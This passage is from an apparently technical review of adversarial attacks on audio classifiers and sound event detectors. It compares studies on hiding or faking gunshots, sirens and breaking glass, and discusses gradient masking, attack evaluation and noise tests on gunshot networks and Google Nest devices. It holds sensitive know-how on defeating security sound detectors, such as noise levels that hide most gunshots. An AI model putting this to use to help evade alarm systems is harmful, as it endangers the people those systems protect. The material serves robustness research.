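Ntalampiras suggests that hiding a threat may be harder than faking one because of "the inherent difficulty in smoothing clipping sound events". On this view, an attack that hides a gunshot has to flatten the abrupt stripe it leaves on the spectrogram so that the sound can pass for background, while an attack that fakes a gunshot only has to add something.

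The limit on each value makes a strong stripe hard to flatten. If one unit on the rescaled spectrogram corresponds to 10 decibels, an attack at ε = 1 can lower the stripe by at most 10 decibels, and a close gunshot can stand out from street noise by much more than that. However, an adversarial perturbation can change the classification without erasing the features a person would recognise. In the linear example, thousands of tiny changes outweighed the evidence for a gunshot and left the gunshot almost intact.

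The saliency map attack's sharp drop in success at hiding threats may have more to do with the attack than with gunshots. The version described earlier only raises values, so it can add a bang to a quiet spectrogram but can't remove one. Ntalampiras doesn't say whether his version could also lower values, but the added patches of energy in his examples fit an attack that only raises them. FGSM and PGD lower values as easily as they raise them, so their low success needs another explanation.

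The network's mistakes when it wasn't under attack offer little support for the idea that threats are hard to confuse with background. It labelled 1.1% of the car crashes as background and never labelled background as a car crash, whereas the attacks succeeded mostly by making background pass as a threat. This evidence is weak because the mislabelled crashes amount to only about 20 seconds of audio.

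A better test would compare the attack's success on gunshots with its success on car crashes. A car crash usually lasts longer than a gunshot and starts less abruptly, so car crashes should be easier to hide if smoothing is the obstacle. Ntalampiras must have had the data to check this, but the pooled success rate doesn't separate the two sounds.

### When the attack fails instead

A low success rate can also mean that the search for an adversarial example went wrong. In gradient masking, such examples exist, but the gradient doesn't lead the attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine new defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Attacks they designed to get around this problem defeated six completely and one partly.

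One of their warning signs is a one-step attack doing better than an iterative one, as happened in the hiding test when FGSM beat PGD. PGD searches the same range more thoroughly, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends the same comparison. It also warns against relying on FGSM alone, because FGSM's inventors never meant it as a strong attack.

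Another sign of a problem is that raising the limit doesn't make the attacks succeed more often. The same is true of the false-alarm results for three of the four attacks, so the problem, if there was one, may have affected both hiding threats and faking them.

The guide also recommends raising the limit until the attack succeeds every time. With no limit, an attacker could replace the gunshot with a recording of rain, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. It doesn't matter that the sounds become unrecognisable, because the purpose is to check the attack. Ntalampiras's hiding curve ends at 15%, so he didn't complete this check. He also didn't try random changes or attacks that work without gradients, either of which can expose masking by succeeding where gradient attacks fail.

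PGD may also have done worse than FGSM because its steps were too few or too small, which can happen even on a network with good gradients. PGD can't change a value by more than the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and Ntalampiras gives neither figure.

### Masking without a defence

Most research on gradient masking concerns defences. Ntalampiras's network had no defence, but overconfidence alone can mask an undefended network's gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes image classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In one small network, the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles tested and for none of the 500 empty ones.

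The cause is rounding. For one filled mark, a larger network produced raw scores of about 49 for "mark" and −49 for "non-mark". When the software converted these into scores that add up to one, the second was so small that it became zero. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss for the correct label, and the gradient of that loss depends on the difference between the scores and the correct answer:

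(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0).

The attack therefore had no direction to move in.

The researchers then repeated the attack with a different loss, the difference between the two raw scores, which doesn't involve the conversion. The results for the small network, after training on a harder set of marks, are especially relevant to gunshots:

| Largest change to a pixel, as a share of the full range | Empty bubbles that became "mark" | Filled bubbles that became "non-mark", ordinary loss | Filled bubbles that became "non-mark", raw-score loss |
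|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | all | none | none |
| 32/255 | all | almost none | all |
| 255/255 | all | none | all |

Filled bubbles really were harder to attack, since they needed a limit about twice as high. But with the ordinary loss, the attack hardly ever changed a filled bubble, even when it could replace the whole image. Masking had made a modest difference between the two directions look absolute. The same could have happened with gunshots. Ntalampiras could then be right that threats are harder to hide, but have greatly overestimated how much harder.

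The parallel is imperfect because the ballot attacks were untargeted, while Ntalampiras aimed at a chosen label. If the target is "non-mark", the difference in the calculation above becomes (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which is as large as it can be. High confidence in the original label therefore doesn't weaken the gradient of a targeted attack in the same way. It can still weaken the gradient if the software rounds the target's score to zero before taking the logarithm, or replaces it with a fixed minimum. Ntalampiras's network gave threats an average confidence of about 99.9%, which is too low for such rounding, but many individual sounds could have been at practically 100%.

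Ntalampiras reports a "normalized" change of about 0.05, which could be a sign of zero gradients. At ε = 1, FGSM should change each value by 1 unless its gradient is zero. If 0.05 is a plain average, only about one value in twenty changed, and the gradient would have been zero for the rest. But he doesn't explain the normalisation, and dividing by the range of the spectrogram values could also produce a small number.

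Rounding can distort a gradient without making it zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that such errors partly explain why the robustness of image classifiers is overestimated. The errors depend on the gap between the two highest raw scores and differ between targeted and untargeted attacks, so they analysed the two types separately. They then rescaled the raw scores before calculating the loss, which made attacks more successful than those using the usual losses on three image collections.

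Extreme confidence can also hinder an attack on text. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the raw scores of a film-review classifier, which raised its average confidence from 97% to 99.98% without changing any of its labels. The classifier's accuracy under one word-swapping attack rose from 20% to 59%, but most of this apparent gain disappeared once the attacker corrected for the inflated confidence. Ntalampiras's network was about as confident as the altered classifier, although swapping words is very different from adjusting a spectrogram.

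### A newer comparison on city sounds

Recent results for sound confirm that a low success rate for FGSM is poor evidence that a network is robust. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) attacked a network that recognised urban scenes from ten-second recordings. With the same limit on how much each recording could change, FGSM produced the attacker's chosen label for 15% of the recordings and PGD for 77%.

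They also attacked a classifier trained on the city sounds in UrbanSound8K. FGSM reached the target label in 12% of attempts, PGD in 30%, the Carlini and Wagner attack in 92%, and their method in 97%. Their method uses a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a short series of numbers and reconstructs it. A second network learns in advance how to alter those numbers for each target label, so a new attack takes about 4 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

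These UrbanSound8K figures are harder to compare. FGSM and PGD could change each audio sample by at most 0.01, while the other two methods had no such limit, and the paper gives no SNR to show how loud their changes were. PGD's step size also equaled its limit, which made its search coarse. The results combine all ten classes, so they don't show how often a gunshot was classified as a harmless sound.

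Ntalampiras's 15% is therefore best read as a lower bound on what an attacker with full access could achieve at ε = 1. The order of his four attacks gives good reason to suspect that stronger ones would hide more threats. The published results don't show whether the cause was masking or poorly chosen settings.

### Deleting and inserting events

Su and colleagues attacked sound event detectors, which output a table with a cell for each class in each frame. They chose one class and a three-second stretch of the recording, and tried to switch those cells off (a deletion) or on (an insertion). An earlier attack could do this, but it often changed other cells too. Someone reviewing the log may notice if deleting a door noise adds a false dog bark elsewhere.

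Part of the difficulty is that detectors use context. The score for one frame depends on what the network heard before and after it, so a change to three seconds of sound can affect frames outside them. Su and colleagues added noise only during the chosen three seconds, and looked for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise L_adv + α · L_pre, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ τ for every audio sample i.

The adversarial loss, L_adv, covers only the target cells. In a deletion, each cell adds −ln(1 − s), where s is its score. A cell with a score of 0.95 adds 3.0 and one with a score of 0.05 adds 0.05, so the attack concentrates on frames where the detector still scores the event highly. In an insertion, each cell adds −ln(s), so higher scores lower the loss.

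The preservation loss, L_pre, compares the scores of all the other cells with the detector's original output. It grows when an event appears or disappears where the attacker didn't intend it to. The weight α sets how heavily the attack penalizes these side effects. A higher value protects the rest of the table but leaves more target cells unchanged. The researchers chose 10 for one detector and 50 for the other. Like ε, τ limits how much the waveform can change.

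One detector was a convolutional recurrent network, which passes information from frame to frame. It was built on a design that won a detection competition in 2017. The other, ATST-SED, is a more recent transformer, which can relate any frame to any other. The test used 1,000 clips from two public collections, DESED (household sounds) and TUT-SED (street sounds). Neither experiment involved gunshots.

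Su and colleagues compared their method with three attacks from speech recognition. One was a Carlini and Wagner attack, which can alter the whole recording. The others were FAAG, which alters only part of it, and ARO, which is designed to make changes that transfer between models.

| Attack | Recurrent: target cells changed | Recurrent: other cells changed | Recurrent: SNR | Transformer: target cells changed | Transformer: other cells changed | Transformer: SNR |
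|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 91.30% | 12.23% | 12.96 dB | 99.11% | 3.57% | 9.32 dB |
| FAAG | 76.65% | 2.13% | 19.42 dB | 50.86% | 0.52% | 13.55 dB |
| ARO | 92.79% | 14.56% | 10.00 dB | 99.20% | 3.55% | 7.28 dB |
| Su and colleagues | 81.81% | 5.18% | 20.16 dB | 91.77% | 0.67% | 13.55 dB |

The new method changed fewer target cells than the Carlini and Wagner attack, but it did much less damage to the rest of the output and added less noise. When it made three two-second edits at once, it changed 83% of the target cells in the recurrent network's output and 97% in the transformer's.

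The researchers put more weight on a combined score, "editing precision", which is the share of all cells, inside and outside the target, that end up as the attacker intended. It was 94.56% for the recurrent network and 99.11% for the transformer. Judging from the published percentages, the target made up only about 2% of the cells for the recurrent network and 3% for the transformer. Leaving the recording alone would therefore score about 98% and 97%, which is better than the attack did on the recurrent network. The separate rates in the table are far more informative.

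Su and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network resisted better because it combines several models. But they allowed changes of up to 0.05 per audio sample for the transformer and only 0.02 for the recurrent network, so the looser limit may explain the gap between 82% and 92% as much as the design does.

The transformer attack would probably also be easy to hear. Its SNR of 13.55 decibels is below the 16 decibels at which Prinz and Flexer found changes to music noticeable. This SNR is an average over the whole clip, so in a ten-second clip of even loudness with noise in only three seconds, the SNR during those seconds would be about 5 decibels lower, or roughly 8.

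### How many threats would a detector miss?

The 82% and 92% are percentages of cells, so they don't measure how often a detector misses an event. If an attack on a three-second event leaves 8% of its cells switched on, the detector still reports about a quarter of a second of it. A clean-up step might discard such a short fragment, but a system that reacts to any positive frame would raise the alarm. The same average could also arise if the failures were concentrated in a few recordings and the attack deleted the event completely in all the others.

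The success rates also combine deletions with insertions, and the paper gives neither separate rates nor the number of edits of each kind. Most sound classes are absent for most of a recording, so edits placed at random would mostly be insertions. The one attack the paper illustrates with real output is also an insertion, a false alarm bell lasting two seconds.

If half of the target cells were deletions, at least 64% of the deletions must have succeeded in the recurrent network and 84% in the transformer, even if every insertion succeeded. But if deletions made up less than 18% of the target cells in the recurrent network, or less than 8% in the transformer, they could all have failed without contradicting the published figures. Such a complete failure is unlikely, but the results can't show whether hiding a sound from a detector is harder than faking one, the question Ntalampiras's experiment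 raised.

### Why 15% and 92% need not conflict

The two experiments used different sounds and ways of counting, and their attacks also had to do different things. The three scores in Ntalampiras's classifier add up to one, so an attack that hides a threat has to make "background" score higher than both "gunshot" and "car crash". A detector scores each class separately, so an attack that deletes an event only has to push one score below the threshold, without making the detector report another sound instead.

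The attacks also differed in quality. Ntalampiras's best hiding result came from a single step, while Su and colleagues refined each perturbation over many steps and chose α and τ separately for each detector after trying a range of values. The limits in the two studies can't be compared because Su and colleagues applied theirs to the waveform and Ntalampiras applied his to the spectrogram.

Gunshots may well be harder to hide than household sounds, but a better attack on Ntalampiras's network might also have hidden most of the gunshots. Both possibilities fit everything the two papers report.

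### An experiment that could decide

To find out, researchers would need to attack one network both to hide threats and to fake them, with the same kind of limit, and report gunshots and car crashes separately. They could also test harmless bangs, such as slammed doors, to see whether abrupt sounds are hard to relabel in general or only when the network has learned to treat them as threats. Changing the waveform rather than the spectrogram would rule out spectrograms that no sound could produce.

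The attacks would have to include PGD with many steps and several starting points, run once with the ordinary loss and once with the difference between raw scores. Doubling the number of steps should not change the result if the search has finished. An attack without gradients, one transferred from a similar network, and random noise of equal energy would provide further checks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) describes six automatic tests that detect when a gradient attack has failed, and a fix for each kind of failure.

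The most useful result would be two curves, one for hiding threats and one for faking them, showing how success rises with the limit until every attempt succeeds. If the raw-score loss brought the curves together, gradient masking would explain the asymmetry. If hiding still needed a much larger change, threats would really be harder to hide from that network, just as filled bubbles were harder to hide on the ballots. Ntalampiras's explanation would gain support if gunshots also needed a larger change than car crashes, and if slammed doors were just as hard to turn into rain or traffic.

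Su and colleagues' data may already contain much of the answer for detectors. They would only need to separate deletions from insertions and count the events that disappeared completely. Applying their method to recordings that contain gunshots would then show whether a gunshot is as easy to delete as a household sound.

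## Which pairs of sound classes are easiest to convert

Nobody appears to have published results for every pairing of a threatening sound, such as a gunshot, siren or breaking glass, with a benign label. A full comparison would give the share of attempts that succeeded for each pair and the size of the change they needed. The available results pool all the classes, break them down by target label alone, or concern musical instruments and spoken words.

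A table comparing pairs would need to show how much each recording was changed as well as the success rate, because a strong enough attack makes every pair look equally easy. Bhattacharya and colleagues reached the chosen label in 97% of attempts on a test set of 936 city sounds. If they attacked each recording once, only about 26 attempts failed, which is too few to rank the 90 possible conversions between ten classes.

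Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) broke down their results by pair in *Did you hear that?*, but for spoken words. They took 50 recordings of each of ten words and tried to make each recording classify as each of the other nine words. Their gradient-free attack repeatedly combines and alters candidate sounds, favouring those that score highest for the target word. It succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts. With 50 attempts per pair, a success rate of 87% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between pairs could be due to chance.

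A table covering three threatening sounds and eight benign labels, with 50 recordings of each threat, would require 1,200 attacks. These would take about two hours at six seconds each, the time Bhattacharya and colleagues report for the Carlini and Wagner attack on city sounds.

### Threats relabelled as everyday sounds

*SirenAttack* (2019) comes closest to showing which pairs are easiest to convert. It tested an attack that needs the model's scores but not its gradients. The researchers picked 150 pairings of a threatening sound with a normal label from each of three sound collections (ESC-50, UrbanSound8K and AudioSet), then attacked three fairly simple classifiers. The attack succeeded in 80% to 85% of attempts on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, and in 91% to 93% on AudioSet.

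These rates are far above the 15% that Ntalampiras reached when hiding threats, but many of the changes were probably audible. The average SNR ranged from 12.8 to 21.6 decibels, depending on the classifier and the collection.

*SirenAttack* has pair-by-pair results for spoken commands, speakers and music genres, but not for sound events. For those it gives only the pooled rates and some examples of successful attacks:

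| Original sound | New label | SNR of each example |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot | Dog bark | 17.1, 17.6, 17.6 and 20.1 dB |
| Gunshot | Children playing | 11.3 and 12.9 dB |
| Siren | Street music | 14.0, 16.3 and 21.0 dB |
| Siren | Crickets | 15.8 dB |
| Siren | Wind | 12.1 and 12.2 dB |
| Breaking | Crickets | 15.9, 25.2 and 29.5 dB |
| Breaking | Clock alarm | 11.5 and 22.2 dB |
| Breaking | Frog | 28.6 dB |

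Each figure describes one successful attack, and the examples come from different classifiers and collections, so the figures don't establish that a gunshot is easier to turn into a dog bark than into children playing. The three conversions of "breaking" into "crickets" differ by almost 14 decibels, much more than the two gunshot conversions do. Relative to the original sound, the loudest change to "breaking" had nearly five times the amplitude of the faintest.

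The paper describes the classifiers tested on the AudioSet examples as trained on UrbanSound8K. That dataset has no "clock alarm" or "frog" class, so it is unclear which labels the classifiers could output.

### Results by target label

Abdoli and colleagues tested their universal perturbations with each of the ten UrbanSound8K classes as the target. The table below shows their results, averaged over five classifiers, for three benign and two threatening targets. It includes both of their methods, one that works sound by sound and one that works in batches.

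| Target label | Sound by sound: success | Sound by sound: SNR | Batches: success | Batches: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children playing | 76.6% | 25.8 dB | 88.7% | 25.9 dB |
| Street music | 78.1% | 25.4 dB | 88.8% | 25.6 dB |
| Air conditioner | 76.2% | 24.9 dB | 88.6% | 25.5 dB |
| Siren | 78.6% | 25.8 dB | 89.4% | 25.3 dB |
| Gunshot | 87.1% | 24.0 dB | 90.5% | 23.9 dB |

With the sound-by-sound method, "gunshot" was clearly the easiest of these five targets to reach, while "siren" was about as hard as the benign ones. Threats were easier to fake than benign sounds by a much smaller margin than Ntalampiras found.

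In the batch results, most success rates on new sounds ended up near 90%, largely because both methods stopped once the perturbation worked on 90% of the training sounds, or after 100 rounds. The loudness of the perturbation is therefore a better guide than the success rate to how hard a target was. By that measure, "gunshot" was the hardest of the five targets, with a perturbation 1.4 to 2 decibels louder than the others.

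Results also differ widely between classifiers, which the averages don't show. On one classifier, the batch method reached "gunshot" more often than any of the other nine targets, and with the faintest perturbation. On another, SincNet+VGG19, "gunshot" needed the loudest perturbation of the ten targets and had the second-lowest success rate. All five classifiers learned from the same collection, so how easy a label is to reach depends on the model as well as the sounds.

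### What a target average leaves out

Each of these success rates combines results for all starting sounds. A high rate for "street music" shows that most city sounds can be misclassified as street music, but gunshots may be an exception.

A perturbation that works on most test sounds could still fail on many or all of the gunshots. On the classifier where "children playing" was hardest to reach, the batch perturbation failed on about 169 of the 874 test sounds. If all ten classes were equally common, only about 87 of the test sounds would be gunshots, so the perturbation could have failed on every one of them. On SincNet, the street music perturbation failed on only about 22 sounds, but all 22 could have been gunshots.

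The rates also seem to include sounds that already belonged to the target class, so a recording of street music that kept its label would count as a success. The effect is probably small. With ten equally common classes, a rate of 88.8% would mean that the attack converted at least 87.6% of the sounds from other classes.

In the examples Abdoli and colleagues list, two universal perturbations changed SincNet's label for a siren to air conditioner, at SNRs of 29 and 34 decibels, and two others changed the label for drilling to gunshot, at 27 and 28 decibels. None of the ten original recordings is a gunshot, so the examples don't show how easily an attack can hide one.

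### The starting sound can matter more than the target

*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* has a table comparing pairs of classes, but the classes are musical instruments. The researchers used 36 recordings, six each of bass drum, snare drum, cello, violin, clarinet and oboe, and tried to make each one classify as each of the other five instruments. They attacked five classifiers with the Carlini and Wagner method and an older one, L-BFGS, both of which search for a small change to the recording.

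The starting instrument mattered more than the target instrument. With L-BFGS, the average SNR was 51.3 decibels for conversions from a snare drum and 60.6 for conversions from a bass drum. The averages by target instrument ranged only from 55.1 to 57.2 decibels. The Carlini and Wagner attack showed the same pattern, and the snare drum was again the hardest sound to convert.

The Carlini and Wagner figures are hard to believe. They range from 93 to 109 decibels, but the same attack averaged 46 to 56 decibels, depending on the classifier, when any wrong label counted as success. Producing one particular label can't require a smaller change than producing any wrong label. Halving the figures would make the two sets of results consistent, so the researchers may have calculated the decibels differently in the two tests, which would not affect the ranking of the pairs.

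A snare hit is short, abrupt and noisy, so it is perhaps the most similar of the six sounds to a gunshot. It was hard to convert, which fits Ntalampiras's suggestion that abrupt sounds are hard to smooth away. But a bass drum hit is also abrupt, and it was the easiest sound to convert with L-BFGS.

Bhattacharya and colleagues' attack produced the chosen label for 97% of city sounds and 94% of ten-second urban scenes, but for only 78% of one-second spoken commands. They suggest that brief, localised sounds are harder to alter with their method than continuous ones. If so, gunshots might also be harder to alter. But length alone can't explain these results, because one of the older attacks they tested did better on the commands (94%) than on the city sounds (77%), and the commands also had a different classifier and more possible labels.

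Some targets are also hard to reach. Prinz and Flexer made "accordion" the target for every other sound because it had been one of the hardest labels to produce in their earlier tests. The Carlini and Wagner attack still succeeded on all but four recordings, but the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 37.4 decibels, compared with about 43 for randomly chosen targets in the test that required at least 180 successes. The accordion changes were therefore roughly twice as large in amplitude.

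The four failures were all recordings of gongs or male singing. Male singing was also the hardest class to attack with untargeted PGD, so it may be hard to convert into any class, not just accordion. The recordings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 11 decibels, so the choice of starting recording can matter more than the difficulty of the target class.

Reversing a pair can also make the conversion much easier or harder. In *SirenAttack*, turning "yes" into "stop" took 10 rounds of the search, while turning "stop" into "yes" took 160. The researchers suspect that the classifier recognises some words more robustly than others. If the same is true of sound events, making a gunshot classify as a dog bark could be much easier or harder than the reverse.

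### Labels that attract many sounds

An attacker who wants to hide a gunshot can usually accept any benign label, so it matters which labels an untargeted attack tends to produce. These are often the same few, regardless of the original sound. When Prinz and Flexer allowed their untargeted attacks to make larger changes, the classifier labelled more and more recordings of different instruments as "gong", "harmonica" or "hi-hat".

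The untargeted test in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* covered a much wider range of sounds, with six recordings from each of 41 classes. The DeepFool attack repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and adjusts the sound until the label changes. A large share of the sounds it altered were classified as "tearing". The Carlini and Wagner attack produced labels spread more evenly over the classes, with "telephone" the most common.

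Abdoli and colleagues' examples for SincNet+VGG19 show the same tendency. One untargeted universal perturbation made the model classify an engine, an air conditioner, a siren and a drill as "children playing", and a car horn as "street music". The other method's perturbation made it classify the same five sounds as "jackhammer" or "drilling". The classifier may simply be responding to the added noise, which is the same each time.

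A threatening sound might therefore be easy to convert into whichever benign label an attack produces most often, even if the two have little in common. But that label changed with the attack, even on the same classifier, so these results don't show that any one benign label is the easiest in general.

### Do similar sounds convert most easily?

*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* examined whether attacks most easily turn a sound into one that resembles it. It found no obvious pairs of classes that the attacks confused with each other, and concluded that the new labels had no clear acoustic explanation.

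In the untargeted test, each attack produced at most 1,230 results across the five classifiers, fewer than the 1,640 conversions possible among 41 classes. A strong pattern, such as nearly all the recordings in one class becoming the same other class, would have stood out, but a moderate preference for similar sounds could easily have gone unnoticed.

The targeted test on instruments is more informative because it includes three pairs of similar instruments: the two drums, the cello and violin, and the clarinet and oboe. With L-BFGS, the change needed to convert an instrument to its pair was slightly fainter, by 0.9 decibels on average, than the change needed to convert it to one of the other four. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, the change was slightly louder, by about the same amount. Since both attacks used the same recordings and classifiers, the resemblance between instruments probably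 had little effect.

The "yes" and "stop" result is also evidence against resemblance as the main explanation. Converting one word into the other took 16 times as many rounds as the reverse, even though their resemblance is the same in both directions.

The linear example from earlier shows why resemblance might not help. The ε needed to change a label is

ε = score gap / (3,920 × average difference between the two classes' weights).

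Two classes that sound alike probably have a small score gap, which makes the attack easier, but the classifier may also give them similar weights, so each change to the spectrogram narrows the gap less. For example, the attack needs an ε of 0.13 when the gap is 1 and the average weight difference is 0.002, but only 0.09 when the gap is 6.9 and the weight difference is 0.02. In this case the less similar pair is easier to convert, even though the classifier initially gives the original label much higher confidence.

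### Fireworks and other ordinary confusions

Fireworks and gunshots would be the most useful pair to test, because people and classifiers can confuse them without any attack. No published experiment seems to have measured the perturbation size needed to turn one into the other. Neither UrbanSound8K nor Ntalampiras's classifier has a firework class.

Ordinary confusion between sounds matters most for false alarms. An attacker could have triggered one in the classifier that mistook most popping plastic bags for gunshots by bursting a bag, without computing a perturbation. A firecracker that the classifier already labels with low confidence might need only a very small change to register as a gunshot.

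A classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on both gunshots and bag pops seldom confused them, so a classifier that has learned two similar classes can tell them apart well. A gunshot's similarity to a firework therefore doesn't by itself make it easy to disguise as one. But error rates on unaltered sounds don't show how easily a perturbation could make a classifier confuse two classes.

In a system with a firework class, that label could still appeal to an attacker because it would be believable to someone who checks the recording of a misclassified gunshot. They would hear a loud bang, which is hard to reconcile with "street music" or "children playing".

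## Noise tests on gunshot classifiers and household detectors

Anyone can make noise, but computing a perturbation requires access to the model or at least to its outputs. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021) tested how much noise it takes to hide gunshots or breaking glass from classifiers they had trained and from Google Nest devices, which listen for breaking glass in homes. They claim in their abstract a success rate of nearly 100% against gunshots with a little white noise, which is equally strong at every frequency.

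Some researchers call noisy recordings adversarial examples, but the noise only masks the sound. In *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested four networks separately with gaps in the sound, random noise and adversarial perturbations, and described the last as the worst case. An attacker with full access to the model can always do at least as well as random noise of the same size, because they could simply use that noise. A noise test therefore gives a lower bound on what a computed perturbation could do at the same loudness.

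### From accuracy to missed gunshots

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh's classifiers each had two labels, such as "gunshot" and "no gunshot". Each classifier's test set had 150 recordings of the threatening sound and 150 of other sounds, and the researchers added noise only to the threatening ones.

White noise at a level of 0.05 lowered the gunshot classifier's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.59. That sounds as if it still recognised most gunshots, but half of the test sounds had no noise in them. If the classifier labelled all of those correctly, as its reported precision suggests, every error was a missed gunshot:

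share missed = (1 − 0.59) × 300 / 150 = 0.82.

The classifier therefore missed about 123 of the 150 gunshots. At most about three of the errors could have been false alarms, because it made only about three errors before the researchers added noise, and noise in a gunshot recording can't change how the classifier labels other recordings. So at least 120 of the errors were missed gunshots, which puts the miss rate between 80% and 82%.

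This is a severe failure, but it isn't "nearly 100%", and the difference matters when someone fires more than once. If the classifier has an 82% chance of missing each shot, independently of the others, it misses all of five shots 37% of the time. At 98%, it would miss all five 90% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because shots from the same gun in the same place aren't independent.

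Traffic and speech noise lowered the accuracy only to 0.92. By the same calculation, the classifier missed about 24 gunshots, or 16%.

Traffic and speech harmed the glass-break classifier more than white noise did, the opposite of the pattern for gunshots. Simple masking would not predict this, because traffic is strongest at low frequencies, where gunshots also have most of their energy, while much of the sound of breaking glass is at higher frequencies, where only white noise is strong. What each network learned during training may have mattered more than how well the noise covered the sound.

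### Why plain noise can do so much

In the linear example, random changes to the spectrogram had almost no effect because they cancelled out. But noise added to the waveform raises the energy in nearly every quiet part of the spectrogram, so most of the changes go in the same direction.

The logarithm makes these changes larger. If the noise in each cell of the spectrogram is 30 decibels below the loudest part of the gunshot, a cell that was 60 decibels below that peak rises by 30 decibels, while one that was 10 decibels below it rises by less than 0.05. The stripe that marks the gunshot hardly changes, but the silence before it and the end of its fading tail disappear. A person would still hear a bang with a hiss behind it, but a network that uses the surrounding silence to identify gunshots may miss it.

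Training on noisy recordings should make a network less dependent on that silence. Gurny and Quinn, who in 2026 still called robust gunshot classification an open problem, recommend training with a range of noise levels, echoes, and the distortion from overloaded microphones. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh also tried retraining and noise removal, and each method recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### Two more gunshot networks

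Later the same year, dos Santos, Kassetty and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Disrupting Audio Event Detection Deep Neural Networks with White Noise*, tested two other networks, one convolutional and one convolutional recurrent. They collected 2,000 gunshot recordings, trained on 1,500 and tested on 500, with an equal number of sounds that weren't gunshots. They added white noise to digital files and left open-air tests for later.

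They report precision (the share of gunshot labels that were correct) and recall (the share of gunshots detected). Because the two classes were the same size, these also give the false-alarm rate, the share of other sounds that the network labelled as gunshots:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1).

| White-noise level | Convolutional: gunshots missed | Convolutional: false alarms | Recurrent: gunshots missed | Recurrent: false alarms |
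|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% | 34% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 2% | 17% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 1% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 65% | 38% |

At a noise level of 0.05, these networks missed 26% and 20% of the gunshots, compared with about 82% in the earlier study. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap, but the noise level is also a poor measure of how strong the noise was relative to each gunshot. If the level refers to a fixed amplitude, the same noise is 20 decibels stronger relative to a gunshot recorded at a tenth of the amplitude. Reporting an SNR for each recording would have made the two studies comparable.

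The paper's claim of up to 100% success is accurate for the convolutional network, which missed every gunshot at the highest noise level, 0.4. The recurrent network missed 89% at that level, but it missed a third of the gunshots even without noise.

The changing false-alarm rates suggest that dos Santos and colleagues also added noise to the other sounds this time, because the networks would have labelled unchanged recordings as before. The second test is therefore more informative than the first, since it shows whether noise hides gunshots specifically or pushes every sound towards the same label.

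As the noise increased, the convolutional network moved toward labeling everything "no gunshot". At a noise level of 0.1, it had lost nearly all its false alarms and most of its detections. An operator could recover some missed gunshots by lowering the alert threshold, provided noisy gunshots still scored higher than other noisy sounds.

Moderate white noise had the opposite effect on the recurrent network. At a level of 0.1, the network detected more gunshots than it had without noise, but it also labelled 43% of the other sounds as gunshots, up from 5%.

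The researchers considered the recurrent network slightly more robust and attributed this to its memory. Its detection rate under noise was high partly because it labeled more sounds as gunshots, whether or not they were, but this doesn't explain its whole advantage. At a noise level of 0.1, its detection rate was still 40 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, compared with 28 points for the convolutional network. At 0.3, neither network could usefully tell gunshots from other sounds.

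The training sounds could partly explain the convolutional network's behaviour. The sounds labelled "no gunshot" were pumps, fans, valves, music and children playing. Fans and pumps make a steady noise over a wide range of frequencies, so the network may have learned that steady noise means no gunshot. The gunshots also came from different collections than the other sounds, and a network can learn to recognise differences in the recordings rather than the events. The training sounds can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent network trained on the same sounds and reacted differently.

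A simple check would be to test the networks on white noise alone. If the convolutional network confidently classified it as "no gunshot" and the recurrent network often classified it as "gunshot", the noise would be pushing each network toward a class as well as masking the shot.

### Breaking glass and Google Nest devices

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh tested Nest devices with both real breaking glass and recordings of it. Google doesn't publish the model, so this was a black-box test.

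| Sound | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real glass, quiet | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Real glass, background noise | 2 of 18 | 11% |
| Real glass, white noise | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| Played-back recordings | 0 of 15 | 0% |

Detection fell by about two-thirds with background noise and by three-quarters with white noise, but the samples are too small to show that noise was the cause. If noise had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 23% of the time for background noise and 19% for white noise, according to Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples.

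Combining the two kinds of noise gives 3 detections in 30, and the probability drops to about 0.06. That is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and combining groups after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. The test also assumes every trial was independent. If the same piece of breaking glass was used to test two devices, the evidence would be weaker than it appears from these figures.

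Noise may still have an effect. If it lowers detection from 33% to 11%, a trial would need roughly 50 to 60 breaks in each condition to have a good chance of showing it.

The result in quiet may matter more to someone relying on the device. With no noise and no attacker, the device missed 12 of 18 breaks. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 59%, but even at 59% it would miss many break-ins. An attacker would also gain little from interfering with the device, because it would often miss the break anyway.

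The only clear difference in the trial is between real glass in quiet and the recordings (Fisher's test, p of about 0.02). A loudspeaker may not reproduce the sound well enough. USA Today's *Alexa can now listen for alarms* (2019) reports Amazon's explanation that breaking glass is hard to reproduce accurately because of its frequency range and energy. If so, testing only with recordings could make a detector look worse than it is.

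### The opposite result on an Amazon Echo

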